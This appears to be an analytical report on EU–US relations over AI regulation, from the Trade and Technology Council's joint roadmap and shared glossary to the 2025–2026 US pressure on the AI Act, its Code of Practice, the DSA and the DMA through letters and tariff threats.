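# EU–US relations on AI: from the Trade and Technology Council to open confrontation

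## What the Trade and Technology Council did on AI, 2021 to 2024

From 2021, under President Biden, the European Union and the United States cooperated on artificial intelligence through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum of American cabinet members and European commissioners. It produced a joint plan for "trustworthy AI" and a common glossary, and set up a communication channel between the two sides' AI safety bodies. From 2025 the second Trump administration publicly attacked EU technology rules and tied them to trade. By 2026 the two sides also disagreed over European access to American models, a US-led AI alliance and the oversight of the most capable systems.

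### A law and a guideline

When the Council began work, the EU was drafting a binding law on AI, the AI Act, while the US was drafting guidance. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024, with its duties applying in stages. It follows a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses or systems that could do more harm. Under the proposal, whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose and on the severity and probability of the possible harm. Software for hiring, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure could fall into that class. The maker of a high-risk system would have to manage risks, use good data, keep documentation, provide for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it.

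The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It is also risk-based and helps organisations find, measure and manage AI risks. But it is voluntary, and organisations that use it decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

Several other European instruments matter to the later disputes. The AI Act puts specific duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The voluntary Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online content and requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society.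 The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains the market power of large platforms. Neither the DSA nor the DMA is an AI law, though American critics often group them with the AI Act.

### A forum that bound nobody

The European Commission proposed the TTC as a lower-stakes way to keep talking to Washington after negotiations on a full transatlantic free trade agreement had failed and President Trump had imposed tariffs. The first Trump administration ignored the invitation, according to CEPA (2024), a Washington think tank. The Biden administration accepted it and helped design the forum, which EU and US leaders launched at a summit in Brussels in June 2021 (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Adaptation or Atrophy?*).

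Ministers met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired for the United States, and Commission Executive Vice-Presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis for the EU. They oversaw ten working groups on subjects from semiconductors to export controls. The group on technology standards produced the AI terminology.

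The Council could not make law. Its documents repeatedly use "intend to" and "plan to", and neither the Commission nor the White House could have committed its legislature to more. Caroline Jeanmaire, then at Oxford, argued in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (2023) that the lack of binding force was partly deliberate, a lesson from the failed trade talks. She wrote that it made negotiation quicker and more flexible but limited its scope. Both sides insisted that the Council would not affect their regulatory autonomy. Even on sanctions against Russia, where the Council's contacts helped speed up export controls, the EU's member states negotiated and made the decisions elsewhere.

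The US and the EU still disagreed about the AI Act while they cooperated. Jeanmaire noted reports that American officials had sent a paper to EU capitals pressing for changes to the draft, notably on general-purpose systems, and that the US wanted a narrower definition of AI in the law. American lobbying against parts of the Act therefore began before the Trump administration's campaign. In 2025 the tone changed, and the US backed its lobbying with the threat of tariffs.

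### The Joint Roadmap

The Council's main work on AI began with an eleven-page plan, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). The plan is dated 1 December, and ministers launched it four days later. It had three strands, each with its own expert group.

One group was to work on shared terms. If a European regulator and an American agency mean different things by "bias" or "robustness", one side can't easily use the other's test results. The group would start by mapping the use of such terms in key documents from each side and in existing international standards.

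A second group worked on standards and tools. Technical standards turn a general requirement, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can check. The EU and US planned to survey the international standards under development and choose those of common interest, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. They would also encourage their experts to take part in the standards bodies, and build a public online repository of metrics and methods for measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems.

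The third group was to monitor risks. It would design a tracker of existing and emerging AI risks, using data on real incidents and harms, and develop tests that both sides could use. The TTC's joint roadmap noted that testing would be difficult because an accuracy score alone is not enough to judge whether a system is fit to deploy, which also depends on where people use it and how much an error would harm them.

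The short-term objectives were mostly preparation: setting up the groups, writing work plans, consulting outsiders, agreeing on criteria for choosing tools and settling on a method for tracking risks. In the longer term, the groups would revise the shared terms, fill the repository, create benchmarks and forecast future risks. None of these objectives had a deadline.

The joint AI roadmap acknowledged that the two sides might differ on who should assess risk, who might be legally responsible for setting up a risk management system, and the right balance between regulation and voluntary measures. These are most of the questions that determine what a rule costs a company. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* that this was not a failure, because the aim was always policies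 that could work together rather than a single set of rules. Omaar's test of success was the work on standards, because European standards bodies had been shutting out experts from foreign firms.

### Sixty-five terms, and the ones left out

The terminology group produced the first result, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which it presented at the fourth ministerial meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. It lists 65 terms in five clusters and, for most of them, gives European, American and final definitions side by side. The European definitions draw on the glossary of the Commission's research centre, the checklist of an EU expert group, EU data protection law and the draft AI Act. The American ones draw on NIST, the Defense Department, a Brookings Institution glossary and technical literature.

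Some entries are short and uncontroversial, such as the definition of an "attack" as an "action targeting a learning system to cause malfunction". In other cases one side adopted the other's text. The final definition of "reliability" is the European one, while "safety" follows an international standard that the American side had put forward. For "profiling", both columns quote EU data protection law.

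An annex lists 41 "pending" terms that the experts did not define because legislators or other institutions were still defining them. They include "artificial intelligence", "provider" and "foundation models", as well as "risk" and "harm", which the roadmap had named among the key terms that needed a common meaning. The annex also lists "artificial general intelligence", three years before the transatlantic dispute over the term "super intelligence".

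The two sides had similar views of risk. According to the appendix to the Joint Roadmap, NIST's draft framework measured risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The proposed AI Act also considered probability and severity. One difference was that NIST counted good consequences as well as bad ones, while the Act was concerned with harm. But the experts had decided not to work on terms used in pending legislation, and "risk" was one of them because the Act was still before the European Parliament and the member states.

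For the second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, in April 2024, the experts added 13 terms and amended 24, after a four-week call for comments drew 34 contributions. The new entries include "prompt" and "confabulation" ("inaccurate or false responses that can appear plausible to the user"), but there is still no entry for "risk". The Parliament had by then voted on the AI Act, so the experts could take their definition of "deep fake" from it and derive their definition of "training data" from it. For "AI system" they used the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the Act also follows closely, so the EU and US probably owe their agreement on this most basic term more to the OECD than to the TTC.

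The experts also noted that 24 of the original 65 terms had drawn no comment, and took this as a sign of emerging consensus. But there were only 34 contributions, so the lack of comment could as easily mean that few people had read the list.

The experts produced their final definition of "trustworthy AI", the central term of the exercise, by joining the European and American definitions end to end. The European definition described such AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The American one was NIST's list of properties, which included safety, security, privacy and explainability.

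Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. With the shared definition, European and American engineers can agree on what to examine: whether the rankings are reliable, whether they put some group at a disadvantage, and whether anyone can explain a score. The company might then save money by running one set of tests for both markets. But the definition also includes the word "lawful", and a shared glossary cannot remove the differences between EU and US law. The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so the company must provide documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, and an authority can act against it if these are missing. In the United States, the same company must obey employment discrimination law, but it can choose whether to use NIST's framework.

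### The fear of pre-emption

Consumer advocates still thought the exercise could do harm. They pointed out that EU product safety and chemicals law already define words such as "safety" and "risk", and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the terms of EU legislation. Technical standards would later supply many important details of the AI Act. If officials in a trade forum defined "bias" too narrowly before then, the definition might not cover every kind of discrimination that European law addresses. The advocates wanted elected legislators to define such terms. They also complained that most consumer groups had no part in consultations on the roadmap, and that it did not require independent evaluators, so companies might evaluate their own systems. Jeanmaire, who was more supportive of the project, also found that the December 2022 process lacked transparency.

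At a public event on the roadmap, the Commission and NIST answered that both sides kept full autonomy and that the TTC would not produce standards, according to the summary in the EU-US Trade and Technology Dialogue's *TTC Working Group 1*. The list of pending terms was a more substantial answer because it kept the experts from working on terms that legislators were still debating.

The experts still defined "bias", the word the advocates had used as their example, and changed the definition between editions. The first edition, from 2023, defined harmful AI bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that lead to unfair outcomes. The second defined bias as a system's "differential treatment of different groups", whether or not anyone had made an error, and gave harmful bias a separate entry. A law based on the 2023 definition might have missed a system that worked as its designers intended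 but still treated people unfairly. No law was based on it. As far as the documents show, the experts borrowed from the AI Act for the glossary, not the other way round, and the fear of pre-emption appears in hindsight to have been misplaced.

The glossary was still of some use as a reference work, which is about all one can expect of a non-binding glossary. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) quoted the glossary's definition of accountability in a government report, as NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* shows.

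### From Luleå to Leuven

At Luleå, Vestager also floated something more ambitious: a voluntary code of conduct on AI, with a draft to follow within weeks. The AI Act was still years from applying, ChatGPT was six months old, and a code that companies could sign would fill the gap. The work then moved to the G7, which brought in Japan, Canada and Britain, and in October 2023 G7 leaders published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. (This is a separate document from the EU's Code of Practice, which is tied to duties in the AI Act.)

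The sixth and last ministerial meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the two sides reaffirmed the risk-based approach and encouraged AI developers to apply the G7 code. One sentence describes, without criticism, the duties that the DSA places on large platforms, though within a year American officials were speaking of that law very differently.

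The new item at Leuven was a dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST. The two were to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends, which the trade press, including Science|Business, took to mean joint work on tools for evaluating AI models. They met in Washington on 11 July. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the agenda centred on watermarking and the authentication of synthetic content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, mainly weather modelling. Although watermarking is a safety topic, the three main subjects did not include the evaluation of advanced models, where a shared method would have mattered most for the companies the AI Act regulates.

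### What came of the plan

Measured against the roadmap, the Council delivered the terms and rather little else that ministers chose to report.

| Roadmap item | Position at the Leuven meeting, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Shared terminology | Two editions published; "risk" and "harm" still undefined |
| International AI standards | Still an aim; the standards results named were in vehicle charging, plastics recycling and additive manufacturing |
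| Public repository of metrics | No mention in the section on AI |
| Tracker of AI risks | No mention in the section on AI |
| Joint tests and evaluations | No joint test reported; the new dialogue was to cover benchmarks and risks |

Jeanmaire wrote in January 2023 that the roadmap had launched a repository, but the ministers' own text, the USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), includes only an aim to build one. The ministers did not mention the repository or the tracker at Leuven, which does not prove that no work took place on them. Still, the ministers listed even small successes and would very likely have included a finished product. By Omaar's test on standards, the AI work had not yet produced a result.

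The Leuven statement closed with a plan to spend the rest of 2024 consulting interested parties about the Council's future. In January 2025, the month President Trump returned to office, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council* (2025) set out scenarios for that future. By March the Council had not met since Leuven, although at least one meeting had been due. The Polish think tank PISM, in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), thought it moderately likely that the Council would continue in a reduced form. That now looks too hopeful. The Council seems to have lapsed without being formally ended, and Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy*, also written under the second Trump administration, calls it "now-dormant".

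The two sides still talk about trade. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined EU trade ministers by video link on 30 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). But they have lost trust in each other, the journalist Mark Scott argues in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026). He traces the turning point for European officials to the White House's attempt to annex Greenland early that year, and finds that hostility has grown even while the two sides' policies on AI governance have been moving closer together.

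## The American case against EU rules, and how it was pressed

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's view of AI regulation on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Over the next twenty months, American officials pressed their case against EU rules in two ways. Diplomats wrote to Brussels about the AI Act and its draft Code of Practice. The president, his cabinet and some members of Congress turned to tariffs and other trade measures against the DSA, the DMA and digital taxes, but their trade threats did not name the AI Act.

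### Vance in Paris

lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025) gives the speech in full. Vance began by telling the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and then made four points. The United States would keep its AI technology the "gold standard worldwide" and wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry" as it was taking off. American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. Lastly, the administration wanted AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

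Vance spent much of the speech inviting other countries to use the American approach as a model if they found it suitable, and he asked Europeans in particular for optimism. Midway through, he warned that the administration was "troubled by reports that some foreign governments are considering tightening the screws" on American technology companies with business abroad. According to CBS News, he added, "America cannot and will not accept that". He did not say which governments or plans he meant. Near the end, he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

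Reports differ on which EU laws Vance criticised. Nover (2025), writing for GZERO Media, included the AI Act among them. Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) described the target more loosely, as the EU's approach to social media and AI. In the transcript, Vance names only two EU laws, the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The transcript's exact wording is unreliable because the person who posted it had used a chatbot to correct the grammar. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reported that he specifically referred to the DSA and the GDPR, so he almost certainly did not name the AI Act. His listeners still had good reason to think of it, since he was attacking excessive AI regulation in an EU capital six months after the Act came into force.

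The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. Scores of other countries did, including European ones and, to some surprise, China. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories pledged to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", and to protect human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. Ten months earlier, at Leuven, American cabinet members were still working with the EU on a shared definition of "trustworthy AI".

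### Four claims

The speech and the documents that followed contain four separate arguments, and they do not all apply to the same laws.

Vance's argument about a young industry is mainly about timing. He said that restricting AI just as it was beginning to take off would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The argument has some force, because legislators who write rules at this stage have to guess at uses nobody has tried, and it is hard to notice when rules keep a product from reaching the market. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technology without asking first. As evidence, Vance said he expected the world to spend $700 billion on AI in 2028, with over half probably going to the United States, and he credited the country's open regulatory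 environment for its lead. The effect of regulation can't be separated from other causes using that figure. Vance himself pointed to another cause when he complained that friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids.

The trade complaint centres on the claim that EU rules fall mainly on American firms. In a February 2025 White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, Trump wrote that foreign rules on digital services burden American companies more than local ones. Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, made the point more sharply at a House hearing in December 2025, saying the DMA's test is whether a company is "large, successful, and, most importantly, American".

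The numbers partly support this claim. *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (Butler, 2025) listed six "gatekeepers", the platforms that the DMA restrains. Five are American: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In 2025 EU regulators fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, X €120 million under the DSA, and Google €2.95 billion under antitrust law, a total of €3.77 billion. The sixth gatekeeper is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so Trump was wrong to say that such measures "give a complete pass to China's largest tech companies".

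A law that applies to the largest platforms will mainly affect American companies as long as Americans own most of those platforms, and this does not prove that its drafters meant to discriminate. But Trump's memorandum does not depend on intent, because in it he promised to act against "disproportionate" burdens as well as discriminatory ones. The charge of discrimination is weaker against the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose AI models apply to the French company Mistral as well as to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

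Vance made the censorship claim about the DSA. He accepted that governments should keep predators away from children online, but objected to stopping adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. In the February memorandum, Trump told three cabinet-level officials to investigate whether EU or British policies lead American companies to build or run their products in ways that undermine free speech. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed technology companies and published a report attacking the DSA. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, complained to EU leaders that their policies restricted Americans' speech.

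That last complaint depends on companies applying the same content policy everywhere, since otherwise a European law would not affect what Americans can read. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, tried to discourage companies from doing so. In letters reported by Tech Policy Press, he warned that "censorship" carried out to comply with foreign rules could break American consumer protection law. A company that obeyed the DSA to avoid action by European regulators might then face action by the FTC.

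The censorship claim has little to do with the AI Act. Vance complained of bias in AI systems, but his examples were image generators in the United States that had drawn George Washington as Black and American First World War soldiers as women. He did not suggest that any EU rule was responsible.

The fourth claim is that compliance costs protect companies that are already large. Vance's example was the GDPR, which he said leaves smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of "massive fines", so that some block users in the EU. A legal department costs roughly the same whether a company has ten thousand customers or a hundred million, so a small firm pays more per customer. Vance added that when a dominant company calls for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit.

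This would be a good argument even if every firm involved were European, but it does not fit well with the complaint about discrimination, in which the victims are some of the largest companies in the world. Each could be true of a different law, since the GDPR applies to firms of all sizes and the DMA only to very large ones. In the fight over rules for AI models, however, Meta and Google were among the loudest opponents, so they evidently did not expect the rules to protect them.

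### The letter from the US Mission

The administration raised the AI Act directly but privately in April 2025. Its diplomatic office in Brussels, the US Mission to the EU, sent a letter to the European Commission and several European governments, according to *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg report by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, called it an official démarche, a formal diplomatic approach to another government.

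The Code of Practice was then in its third draft. Thirteen experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European lawmaker Marietje Schaake, were writing it for the Commission, and about 1,000 interested parties had commented. Companies that signed would disclose information about their models, including the data used for training, to authorities and customers, and would adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Those whose models carried "systemic risks" would also have to reduce them.

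The Mission asked the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act, or at least to revise the Code. It wanted more flexibility, less prescriptive wording, closer alignment with the Act and stronger protection for trade secrets. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and also raised concerns about the Act as a whole. The Mission offered European officials talks with American technical experts. It argued that changes to the Code would "better enable AI innovation", echoing the Commission's own new emphasis on innovation.

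The fallback request, to change the Code, was the more realistic of the two that spring. The Commission was overseeing the Code and could have it changed, but the dates on which the Act's duties begin are set in the law, and only the EU's legislators can move them.

The best argument in the Mission's letter was that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it may face closer scrutiny under the Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales for developers of advanced models. If experts add duties that legislators left out, companies may feel compelled to accept rules that nobody voted for. Consumer advocates had a similar concern about the Trade and Technology Council's glossary, but they feared that officials would make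 the law too weak.

But Haeck points out that legislators had failed to settle some of the hardest questions about these models in early 2024 and had left the detail to the codes. A code that only repeated the Act would have been useless, so the objection has to be judged item by item. A Google executive named two items, copyright and third-party testing of models. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology lobby group, complained that the drafters had spent time on a proposal that legislators had explicitly rejected.

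As these examples suggest, companies had made many of the Mission's points first. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February and said that Meta would not sign it in that form. He also said that the administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure officials understood "what we experience". European critics saw this as ordinary corporate lobbying with government backing. Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the Code should not aim primarily to please model providers. CCIA replied that providers were only 5 per cent of the groups involved in the drafting.

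The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 May for the Code. Neither Haeck nor Volpicelli and colleagues report a tariff threat in the letter. Haeck observes that the administration had opposed the AI rules less publicly than the DSA and the DMA.

### Tariffs, steel and a list of companies

The pattern is clearest when the American moves stand side by side.

| Date | American move | Rules named | AI Act named? |
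|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | DSA, GDPR | No |
| February 2025 | White House memorandum and fact sheet | Digital taxes, DSA, DMA | No |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission | AI Act, draft Code of Practice | Yes |
| August 2025 | Joint statement with the EU on the Turnberry deal | Only "unjustified digital trade barriers" | No |
| August 2025 | Trump's threat of tariffs and chip restrictions | Digital taxes, digital services and digital markets rules | No |
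| November 2025 | Offer of lower steel tariffs | Digital rules in general; dispute mainly over DSA and DMA | No |
| December 2025 | Threat against named European firms | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives; dispute mainly over DSA and DMA | No |
| June 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff | New digital services taxes | No |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers' call for a Section 301 investigation | DSA, DMA | No |
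| October 2026 | Renewed warning on steel | DMA | No |

In the February 2025 memorandum, Trump made it American policy to answer unfair foreign taxes, fines and regulations with tariffs. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to renew investigations of the digital services taxes that France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain levy on the revenue of large online companies. Those investigations fall under Section 301, the US trade provision that lets Washington investigate and retaliate against foreign practices it finds unfair. The memorandum names no EU law, but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), said the administration would scrutinize the DMA and the DSA.

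Officials were to consider any regulation that could inhibit the "growth or intended operation" of American companies, and any practice that could put their intellectual property at risk. Both descriptions could cover the AI Act, even though it was not named. The Mission's request for better protection of trade secrets reflected a similar concern.

In April the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA. A spokesman for the National Security Council called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion", according to MLex's *US says EU's malicious targeting of American firms* (2025). Bloomberg reported the Mission's letter two days later, and the timing probably made the two complaints look more like a single campaign than they were.

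Trump and the EU then reached the Turnberry deal on 27 July 2025. The United States would charge a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods, and the EU would remove its tariffs on American industrial products. The written terms appeared on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). Only one of its nineteen points deals with digital rules. The two sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase they did not define. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees (charges on online companies for the traffic they send over telecoms networks), and both sides agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

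Elsewhere in the statement, the EU made specific commitments on several laws that bothered Washington, including its deforestation regulation, its carbon border levy and two laws on corporate sustainability. It made no comparable commitments on the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act, and the Commission said that changes to the DSA and the DMA had not been up for negotiation. The statement does cover trade in AI chips. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements like those of the United States to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

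Within a week, Trump wrote on Truth Social that digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations were "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American technology", and threatened "substantial" new tariffs on countries that kept them. He also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips. He named no country, but his wording closely matches the titles of the DSA and the DMA. Export restrictions on the EU would have covered the same kind of goods that it had just said it would buy.

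The Turnberry deal had left US tariffs of 50 per cent on European steel and aluminium in place, which gave Washington more specific leverage. On 24 November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels. Lutnick said Washington was talking to the EU about rolling back its technology rules, and in exchange "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

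Other accounts of the day describe the demand in milder terms. *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (Corlin, 2025) reports that Lutnick asked the EU to apply its rules in a "more balanced" way rather than remove them. The US Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* also says he urged a "balanced approach" to digital regulation. Greer complained about enforcement, which he called "quite aggressive at times". European Newsroom identified the DSA and the DMA as the laws most in dispute.

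In December, after the EU fined X under the DSA, Greer's office accused Europe of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers, and warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European ones. The companies it named included Mistral, the leading European developer of general-purpose AI models. *The Trump administration says it could go after Spotify* (Smith, 2025) also lists DHL, Siemens, SAP and Spotify, and The Jakarta Post (2025) adds Amadeus, Capgemini and Publicis. Mistral was named as a European service provider that sells to Americans, and the threat had no stated connection with the AI Act. The measures under consideration included a Section 301 investigation, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025).

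Seven months later, in a letter of July 2026, some members of Congress were still urging Trump to use Section 301 against the DSA and the DMA, arguing that the laws fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Trump had meanwhile threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Two days after Stanciuc's article, Greer said that a DMA fine on Google created uncertainty for the Turnberry deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US trade representative says*, 2026).

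In October 2026 Washington renewed its steel offer, this time as a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission passed this message to EU governments, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on Mastodon. As reported, the demand was narrower than Lutnick's a year earlier. There was still no settlement on 1 December, when Euronews published *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

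The AI Act was most likely absent from these threats because American companies were being fined under other laws. The protests of April 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 all followed fines under the DMA or the DSA, while the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply only in August 2025. The Code was also still a draft when the Mission wrote its letter, so technical comments had a fair chance of changing it without a tariff threat.

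Not every American threat over "digital rules" was therefore a threat over AI. The letter is direct evidence of pressure on the AI Act, and the steel offer of pressure on the DSA and the DMA. But Lutnick's "balanced approach" had no clear limits, so a European official seeking lower steel tariffs in November 2025 could reasonably have thought that a concession on AI would help.

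## The Commission's answer, and whether it gave way

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke in Paris on the same day as Vance. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she briefly defended the AI Act, saying that it gives 450 million people "one single set of safety rules" instead of 27 national ones and that safety is in the interest of business. She then promised to cut red tape. Most of the speech was about how Europe could become a leader in AI by using it widely in industry, sharing computing power and cooperating across borders. Near the end, she announced that the EU would add €50 billion to the €150 billion pledged by investors and industry.

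Bortoletto (2025) wrote in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* that Brussels appeared to be aligning itself with Washington. But von der Leyen also rejected the idea that Europe should copy others, and she did not offer to drop the Act. For the next year and a half, the Commission continued to defend the Act while promising to lighten it.

### The case for the rules

The Commission's strongest argument is about the single market. Without the Act, member states would probably write their own AI laws, and a company selling across Europe would have to follow all of them. Republicans in Washington had the same worry about American states in 2025, when they tried to block state AI rules for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from Trump's budget bill, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. Avoiding separate national laws is a good reason to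 have one European law, though it does not settle how strict that law should be.

The Commission also argues that people will use AI more readily if they trust it. Its *AI Act* page gives the example of a person turned down for a job or a public benefit. The applicant often can't find out why an AI system reached its decision, and so can't tell whether it was unfair, and older laws give only partial protection. A hospital or a bank would probably buy more readily from a supplier that has had to document and test its product. But the page has no figures on adoption, so the Commission's claim remains a plausible guess.

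On trade, the Commission held that the EU legislates for its own market. When Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in August 2025, a spokesperson replied that the EU and its member states had the sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. The United States likewise expects foreign companies that sell to Americans to follow its rules. In any case, the Commission could not have traded away the AI Act on its own, since only the Parliament and the member states can amend it.

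The Commission's public response to the US Mission's letter was short, and Agence Europe summarised it in the headline *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. Spokesman Thomas Regnier presented the Code as a voluntary aid, telling Haeck that companies that signed would get "increased trust" from the AI Office and less paperwork. In the same week he answered the opposite complaint, from campaigners who said the Commission had let Big Tech weaken the Code. Regnier told Euronews (2025) that nobody had received "structural favouring".

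### Who is covered, and at what cost

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. Every provider that puts such a model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the data used to train it. Unless the model is free and open-source, the provider must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it. These duties cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the European firms Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba if they offer their models in the EU.

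Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be affected. Its three examples were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all American.

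A threshold based on computing power applies regardless of nationality, but only companies that can afford enormous numbers of chips will cross it, and in 2025 most of those were American. The charge of discrimination is unconvincing because no European model of the same size escapes the duties. The nearest thing to a European preference is the simpler reporting that the Code allows small and medium-sized providers. In *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, William Fry expects this to help smaller European research labs, but American start-ups can use it too.

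The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or to measure capability instead. Either change would free many companies from the heavier duties. A larger share of the companies still covered would probably be American, so lighter regulation could make the law look more discriminatory.

Evidence on costs is poor, and most of it concerns high-risk systems. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation used a study made for the Commission to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the study objected that its cost rates applied only to firms that were not already doing any of the required work.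 All these forecasts predate the technical standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is better evidence, though it gives no amount. It admits that the burden has been "heavier than expected" because standards and national authorities were late.

For the most advanced models, the Code at least specifies what testing requires: qualified evaluators, computing power and enough time, which the safety chapter puts at 20 business days or more for most evaluations. The evaluators' wages are probably trivial for a company that trains such models. Four weeks of testing before a launch could matter more if a competitor is about to release its own model.

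### How the Code was finished

The Commission was in an awkward position after it missed the 2 May deadline. The Code was supposed to add detail to a law from von der Leyen's previous term, but her new Commission had promised to simplify the rulebook, as the European Parliament's research service pointed out (EPRS, 2025). European companies were also asking for a delay. In early July, 46 chief executives, including Mistral's, called for a two-year pause. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this would have covered the duties for general-purpose AI models.

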